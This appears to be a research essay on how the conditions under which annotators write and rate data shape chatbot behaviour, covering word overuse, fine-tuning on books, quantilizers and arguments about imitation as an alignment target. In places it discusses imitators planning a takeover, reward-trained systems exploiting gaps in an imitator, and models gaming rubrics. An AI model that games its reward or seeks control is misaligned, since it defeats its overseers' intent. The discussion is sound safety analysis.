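Imitation trains a model to show a habit about as often as it appears in the data. Preference training can make the habit far more common, because if annotators prefer responses with it even slightly more often, those responses earn a higher score every time. Chatbots' frequent use of words like "delve" may be an example.

For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, stopping once they had 50. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. Juzek and Ward then had ChatGPT summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals.

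The 21 words were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which makes pretraining an unlikely cause. A popular theory held that annotators in countries such as Nigeria use "delve" more in their own English. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, but most of the samples they checked had only about a million words, too few to reliably estimate how often people use a word this rare.

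They also compared two versions of Llama 2, one only pretrained and one further trained as a chatbot. ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as people's to the pretrained version, but clearly more predictable to the chatbot version. This suggests a cause in the training after pretraining, though the comparison can't show whether demonstrations or preferences are responsible. When 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words, they showed no clear preference overall but disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence.

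The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), has a better design. The researchers had two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, one only pretrained and one with later training, continue the same 9,853 half-abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times per million in the text from the version with later training. The researchers then generated thousands of abstracts, left out any with the best-known "AI words", and made 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of the newly identified overused words and the other had few. People in countries where AI companies often hire annotators, mostly in Africa, chose between the abstracts in these pairs. In the 4,039 choices left after exclusions, they chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

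Juzek and Ward call this 52.4% share a highly significant preference, but their simplest test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. They also fitted a model that accounts for repeated choices, but they report only that the share differs from zero, not whether it differs from 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

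Even a real preference of this size would need a lot of amplification. In the formula for reward models, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Preference training ideally multiplies the relative probability of two responses by

e^(score gap / β)

where β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the better-liked response becomes about 2.6 times as likely relative to the other. "Nuanced" became roughly 85 times as common, and the gap of 0.096 was between whole abstracts that differed in many words. A smaller β or repeated rounds of training could close some of the distance, and so could company annotators with stronger tastes than these participants. "Nuanced" is an awkward case for the theory in any event, because in pairs where it appeared in the wordier abstract, that abstract won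 only 46.6% of the time.

The two studies make it likely that training after pretraining causes the overuse, but they give much weaker evidence that human raters' taste is the reason. The words might already be in the demonstrations, especially if a chatbot wrote them. If raters do like the words, it could be because the raters are young, since nearly all of the overused words were becoming more popular before chatbots existed. The task could also be the cause, since somebody skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take "underscore" as a sign of quality, much as an annotator without an opinion may pick the longer reply. The experiment is poorly suited to detecting skimming because the researchers excluded 187 of the 400 participants, most of them for failing attention checks.

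### Training on books

Published books provide a useful comparison because people wrote them for readers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, compete with three chatbots at imitating 50 well-known authors. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what to write, and earned $75 for a passage of up to 450 words. The chatbots worked from the same brief. The writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written which, and never judged their own.

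Writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After fine-tuning, the writers preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs for quality and 81% for closeness to the author's style. Ordinary readers slightly preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analyzes the same contest with 516 ordinary readers. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted chatbots as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Clichés accounted for part of the expert readers' dislike of detectable text before fine-tuning, and for almost none of it afterwards. Different training text can evidently replace the familiar chatbot style, so that style is not a limit on what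 the model can write.

This result does not show that natural writing is better than paid writing. Authors and publishers also sell books, and editors review them. The human passages that lost were paid work written to a detailed brief in somebody else's voice, so they may not show what these writers do best. The fine-tuned models also had, on average, 583 times as much text to learn from as the prompted ones. A fair test of collection conditions, which this study did not include, would fine-tune one copy of a model on books and another on an equal amount of commissioned prose.

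Changing who judges the writing can also help. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, treating each edited version as better than the original. When they used one of these models to choose among possible revisions, experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time.

### How few examples it takes

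All this matters partly because fine-tuning can noticeably change a pretrained model. In the books contest, readers liked the models trained on smaller collections of an author's work just as much as those trained on larger ones. The collections ranged from about 1 million to 11 million tokens, judging by the training costs that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Some authors may be easier to imitate than others, which could hide an effect of quantity, but even the smallest collections were enough to change the models' style.

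*Llama 2* (2023) suggests that relatively few demonstrations can be enough to fine-tune a model. Touvron and colleagues at Meta stopped collecting them after 27,540. They examined 180 examples, found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those the annotators had written, and moved more of their effort to preference data. That could mean that the model was very good or that the demonstrations were mediocre. They also report that data from different vendors led to markedly different results, as one would expect if the conditions under which data is collected affect the model.

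In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without preference training. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Three-quarters of the examples came from forums and how-to sites, where people were writing for readers, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. The paper therefore doesn't show how well a model would do with 1,000 ordinary paid demonstrations, though many people cite it as proof that a company needs few of them.

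Later tests support the conclusion about style better than the one about ability. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues compared pretrained models with their chatbot versions token by token. The most likely next token was usually the same for both, and the differences were mostly stylistic, such as linking words and disclaimers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that a model learned the format of a maths answer from a handful of examples, but its accuracy kept improving as the researchers added more.

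A model can pick up annotators' habits even from a small dataset, because it quickly learns traits such as how a reply opens, how much it hedges and whether it asks a question. A small amount of new data can also change these traits. When the LIMA researchers added 30 conversations to their 1,000 examples, the share of excellent replies in their small test of longer conversations rose from 45% to 76%. A company that added a few hundred exchanges with real tenants might see a similar jump in how its model handles a vague question about a lease, but preference training could still undo the improvement if the judges see only the next reply.

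## The argument about imitation as an alignment target

A few hundred exchanges with real tenants are worth collecting only if imitating people is a good way to make a model behave well. Imitation is appealing because people know roughly what librarians and lawyers will and won't do, and a model that acted like them would stay within similar bounds. It would also follow unwritten norms. For example, no guideline tells annotators not to suggest arson as a way to end a lease, because no annotator would suggest it.

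### Proposals for copying people

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the simplest version in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A "copycat" predicts what its user would do in a situation and does the same. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't make an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. To define what a user would do in a machine's place, Christiano imagines them operating it by remote control while still acting in their own interest, whereas an annotator works for somebody else's benefit.

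Christiano concluded that the copycat was seriously flawed, because a machine that can't match a person may copy the wrong part of what they do. Suppose a person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and drops them the rest of the time. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them just as the person does. Because the person never stacks them slowly, the robot's best imitation by many natural measures is to drop them every time. Similarly, a model that can't reproduce a lawyer's judgement about a lease might copy the confident tone of her demonstrations instead.

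In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano suggested that the person could do the task in a way that is easy to imitate. An AI evaluator tries to tell the person and the machine apart, while the machine tries to pass for the person and the person tries to pass for the machine while still completing the task. OpenAI took a simpler step in this direction with a model that could search the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues explain that they set up a text-based browsing task that people could perform, which let them train models to imitate demonstrations that were, by design, unlike ordinary browsing.

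HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's attempt to define a person's considered judgement. A person answers a question with help from a machine that imitates how the same person would answer with the same help, so each simulated copy can consult further copies. Christiano hoped this could work if the person was suitably prudent and wise. The conditions under which the person answers also matter, because they affect every copy. If an answer draws on ten others, each with a 1% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is about 10%. If hurried work raises the 1% to 4%, that chance rises to about 34%, though the person at the top might notice some of the mistakes.

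Christiano also proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which takes the action it expects a human overseer to rate highest after considering it at length. He expected this design to fail gracefully, so that an apathetic overseer who rated actions superficially would get a lackadaisical agent rather than a hostile one. On this view, annotators who reward long replies without reading them would get a chatbot that rambles. But Christiano also warned that such an agent might find actions that people rate highly only because they don't understand them. And few annotators have time to consider a reply at length.

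### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) combines copying people with pursuing a goal. A system that only maximises a goal may do something terrible that the goal's description failed to rule out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that reduces cancer rates by increasing the rate of another terminal illness. People would hardly ever do that, so a quantilizer starts from the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top share, q, which is the top 10% when q is 0.1.

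Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Restricting the choice to a tenth of the distribution makes any action at most ten times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the hidden cost of an action, and is never negative, then multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting as people do. This bound holds even if nobody can say what the hidden costs are, which is how the method makes use of unwritten norms.

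The guarantee weakens as the behaviour in D gets worse. Suppose, for illustration, that people advising someone they will see again give seriously harmful advice in 1 reply out of 1,000. A quantilizer based on their replies, with q at 0.1, would give such advice in at most 1 reply out of 100. If being paid to write under time pressure raises the human rate to 4 in 1,000, the quantilizer's limit rises to 4 in 100. To get back to 1 in 100, a developer would have to raise q to 0.4 and choose from the top 40% of actions, giving up much of the advantage over plain imitation.

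Paid annotation could also make the human data less harmful to imitate. A reviewer who rejects dangerous replies removes them from the training data, and an annotator with time to look up the law may give safer advice than a friend would.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, makes explicit how quantilization's guarantee depends on the demonstrations. Carey calls demonstrations "k-adequate" if their average hidden loss is at most k, and the guarantee then weakens by k/q. Carey reasons that teachers may leave a requirement out of their instructions as long as they demonstrate it. But an annotator who has no tenant to talk to can't demonstrate asking about the lease and using the reply.

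Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people controlling a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. On all three, quantilizers beat systems that maximised a flawed goal. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

The bound can also fail when actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. Suppose people choose each of two actions half the time, one with a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other with a hidden benefit of 1,000. On average people do no harm, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose the harmful action every time. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) concludes that if hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.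 At q = 0.1, a quantilizer can be a hundred times as likely as a person to make a particular pair of independent choices, and a long conversation involves many choices.

Nobody trains chatbots as quantilizers, which LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes as "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. But developers do something similar when they penalise a model during reinforcement learning for drifting from an earlier version. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had fine-tuned that earlier version on demonstrations written mostly by paid workers, so those demonstrations determined what behaviour the model was penalised for drifting from.

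*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a penalty can keep a system close to an imitation of trusted people without keeping it close to the people themselves. A trusted adviser might never tell a tenant to forge a letter, but an imitator that has seen limited data can't rule it out and might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator has to allow for more such possibilities in unfamiliar situations, and a system trained to earn reward can exploit them. In the paper's mathematical model, the penalty can safely be loosened only extremely slowly as training data grows. The paper proposes instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

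This problem would remain even if every demonstration came from a natural conversation. The conditions of data collection create a separate problem, because annotators may behave differently at work than they do elsewhere.

### The argument in three premises

The doubt about paid data can be put as an argument:

1. A model trained by imitation copies how people behave under the collection conditions.
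2. That behaviour differs systematically from how people act for their own purposes.
3. The case for trusting imitation rests on copying how people act for their own purposes.

If all three premises are true, the case for trusting imitation does not automatically cover models trained on paid data. These models could still be safe, but someone would have to show it by other means.

**Premise 1.** Fine-tuning may mostly select among behaviours that the model learned in pretraining, and the evidence for this is fairly good for style. Selection is enough for the premise to hold. If a pretrained model can answer like a librarian or like somebody filling in a form, and the demonstrations all come from people filling in forms, fine-tuning will make the form-filling manner more common.

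The objection is stronger for situations that no annotator wrote about. A model may then imitate its pretraining data, which includes novels, arguments and instruction manuals as well as helpful advice. Premise 1 is therefore most secure for everyday habits, such as how often a chatbot asks a question, and least secure for the rare emergencies that worry safety researchers most. People's trust in human conduct doesn't clearly carry over to those emergencies either, because the model may not be copying anyone in particular.

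**Premise 2.** Ordinary speech also responds to incentives. People flatter their bosses, and shop assistants are paid to be cheerful. Copying people at work is also normal in AI. Christiano (2016) noted in *How common is imitation?* that translation systems copy human translators and object recognition systems copy human labellers. Few people would want a translation system to copy how bilingual friends chat instead.

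This objection refutes the idea that payment makes behaviour unnatural, since a lawyer's letter to a client is both paid work and real communication. But the client can reply to the letter and suffers if it is wrong, while an annotator's imaginary tenant cannot reply or suffer. The evidence fits this distinction. Hired people asked natural questions when the task made them curious, and crowdworkers giving emotional support to a live partner asked many follow-up questions. There is much weaker evidence that payment itself makes people's work worse.

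Premise 2 is therefore true of particular habits under particular task designs, not of every paid response. Better pay would not necessarily fix a difference caused by the lack of a listener.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what people are trusting imitation to prevent. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a strong case that an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept extinction. A model that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be easy to distinguish from a person.

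This reasoning applies to tired annotators as well as devoted friends. An annotator who writes "check your lease" on their fortieth item is no more likely to seize control of the world than someone writing to their sister. Premise 3 is false for this purpose, because almost any kind of human conduct is good enough to imitate.

Other objections to Cohen and Hutter's case have little to do with pay. The forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a system able to copy human decisions may have to learn planning, and could end up pursuing its own goals. Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this by distinguishing human planning from optimal planning. People plan a bit lazily and don't take over the world just to guarantee a result, so a good predictor of people has no reason to do so either. A comment on another post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, raises the concern that people, and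 therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme circumstances. Paid data does little to settle this, because annotators who write about emergencies are not experiencing them.

The argument applies less well to text from chatbots. If an annotator secretly has a chatbot write a demonstration, a model trained on it learns to be indistinguishable from another model. The demonstration may be harmless, but the history of human behaviour is no longer direct evidence that it is.

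Premise 3 is much stronger when developers hope a model will pick up unwritten norms. People learn when to ask a question or soften bad news partly from how others react. A model can learn those norms from demonstrations only if the annotators followed them while annotating, and a format that allows only one reply prevents some of them from appearing.

A good objection to premise 3 remains. A company may want its assistant to follow a written standard rather than talk as people do among themselves, and it may hire annotators to show what the standard looks like in practice. A difference from ordinary conversation might then be what the company hired them to produce.

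### What annotators are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, which offers a way to decide when that objection succeeds. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Coyne mainly discusses people who judge responses, but the distinction is also useful for thinking about people who write them.

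Suppose the guidelines contain an example with three numbered steps, and annotators copy that format in nearly every reply.

| Role of the annotators | What they contribute | Does the copied format matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgement, applied to new cases | No, if the designers wanted that format |
| Evidence about facts | Knowledge the designers lack | Only if it distorts or squeezes out the facts |
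| Evidence about a community | What people believe or prefer | Yes, because the company would mistake its own example for public taste |
| Authority | A decision on the public's behalf | Yes, because the company has steered the decision |

Some faults are errors whatever role annotators play. Picking the longer reply without reading it, for example, provides neither knowledge nor a considered decision, and no designer wants annotators to do it.

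Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. Coyne classes a 2022 Anthropic project as evidence. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them for agreement. But it also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' independent judgement, perhaps unavoidably.

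Instructions often leave annotators' role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but were not told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree. If so, some of what looks like carelessness in preference data comes from careful annotators who understood their role differently.

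If a company selects annotators for agreeing with its researchers and corrects them when they don't, it has weaker grounds for saying that its model learned how people in general behave. Coyne calls this sort of mismatch between claim and practice "misattribution" and warns that it can make a company's responsibility for harm appear to shift to its annotators.

Coyne recommends choosing a role for each quality a company wants in a model, rather than one role for the whole dataset. A company may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral. It should consult community standards about what is offensive, rely on knowledgeable people for medication doses, and seek binding public input on whether to take a stance in political controversies. The objection to premise 3 therefore works well for tone but badly for offensiveness, because a written standard meant to reflect a community can be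 wrong about it.

### When people write the standard

Rubrics and automatic checks weaken premise 1, because the model no longer has to copy a person's response. But people still write most of the standards, and their working conditions can affect what they write. For example, a rubric writer who is short of time may list criteria that are easy to check and leave out those that are hard to put into words.

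An omission can do more damage in a rubric than in a demonstration. A rubric for the landlord question might give 3 points for explaining notice periods, 2 for suggesting a written letter and 1 for a polite tone, but none for asking when the tenant is leaving. A reply that only asks for the date might then earn 1 point out of 6, while a full answer based on a guess about the date would earn all 6. A model that imitated the annotators perfectly would still ask as often as they did, but training against this rubric would push how often the model asks towards zero.

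The argument about imitation applies less to models trained to find whatever scores well on a rubric, but that gives little reassurance. Developers can't assume that such a model only does what people do, so its safety depends on the rubric and on any penalty for drifting from an earlier model, which may itself have learned from paid demonstrations.

In constitutional AI, a model judges responses against written principles, so no annotator ranks the responses. Coyne describes the usual version as a mixture of roles, in which designers extend their own judgement by choosing the principles and the model interprets the words using what it learned in pretraining. In collective constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, while in inverse constitutional AI, a model extracts them from people's annotations. The inverse version could turn annotators' shortcuts into rules. If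 annotators favoured long replies because they were skimming, the extracted principle might read "prefer thorough answers", and its wording would not show that it came from skimming.

Premise 1 also applies to model-written demonstrations, because a model that imitates another model's replies also copies habits that model learned from its own annotators. Recording that the text is synthetic doesn't reveal the conditions those annotators worked under.

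An annotator's manner influences training least when outputs are checked automatically, because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of how its comments are worded. People still choose the problems and may write the tests, so their working conditions can affect what a model becomes good at. Those conditions have little effect on how the model talks, unless the training also rewards the explanation that comes with the code. Companies also continue to buy golden outputs and reasoning traces for models to imitate, and the original argument applies to that part of the training.

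### Remedies

Different remedies address different premises, and a company could waste a lot of money on the wrong one.

| Remedy | Premise it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use logged conversations | 2 | Chatbot logs contain real questions, but a chatbot wrote the replies |
| Record collection conditions | 1 | A model can't learn how people behave in conditions nobody tried |
| Repeat some items | 2, where annotators guess or have no opinion | Misses habits that people show every time |
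| Vary pay and audience | 2 | Costs more and tests only the chosen conditions |
| State whose standard applies | 3 | Doesn't show that annotators followed it |

Logged conversations are the most obvious remedy, but chatbot logs replace only the invented prompts. To replace the demonstrations as well, a company would need conversations in which a person gave the answers, such as chats with a library or a tenants' advice line. The advisers might be paid, but they would be answering a real person. The company would need permission to use the transcripts, and a model trained on them would still lack access to what the speakers already knew.

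Recording the conditions takes little extra work, since platforms already have records of how long an item took and what it paid. A developer could then train a model on data labelled with these conditions and prompt it to respond like an unhurried annotator. But the labels are of little use if everyone worked under the same conditions, so a company that records the conditions should also vary them.

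Varying the audience would probably be most informative. A company could give all annotators the same prompts and hourly rate, then randomly assign half to write a single reply to an imaginary tenant and half to chat with a real one. Comparing piece rates with hourly pay would then show whether pay matters when the audience is the same. Both comparisons would test premise 2 directly, and the chats would also produce usable demonstrations.

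A test like this can be small if the effect is large. Suppose annotators ask a question in 3% of replies to an imaginary tenant and 30% of replies to a real one. About 30 replies per group, each from a different annotator, would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate rose only to 6% with a real tenant, the company would need about 750 replies per group. If each annotator wrote several replies, it would need even more in total, because one person's replies tend to resemble each other.
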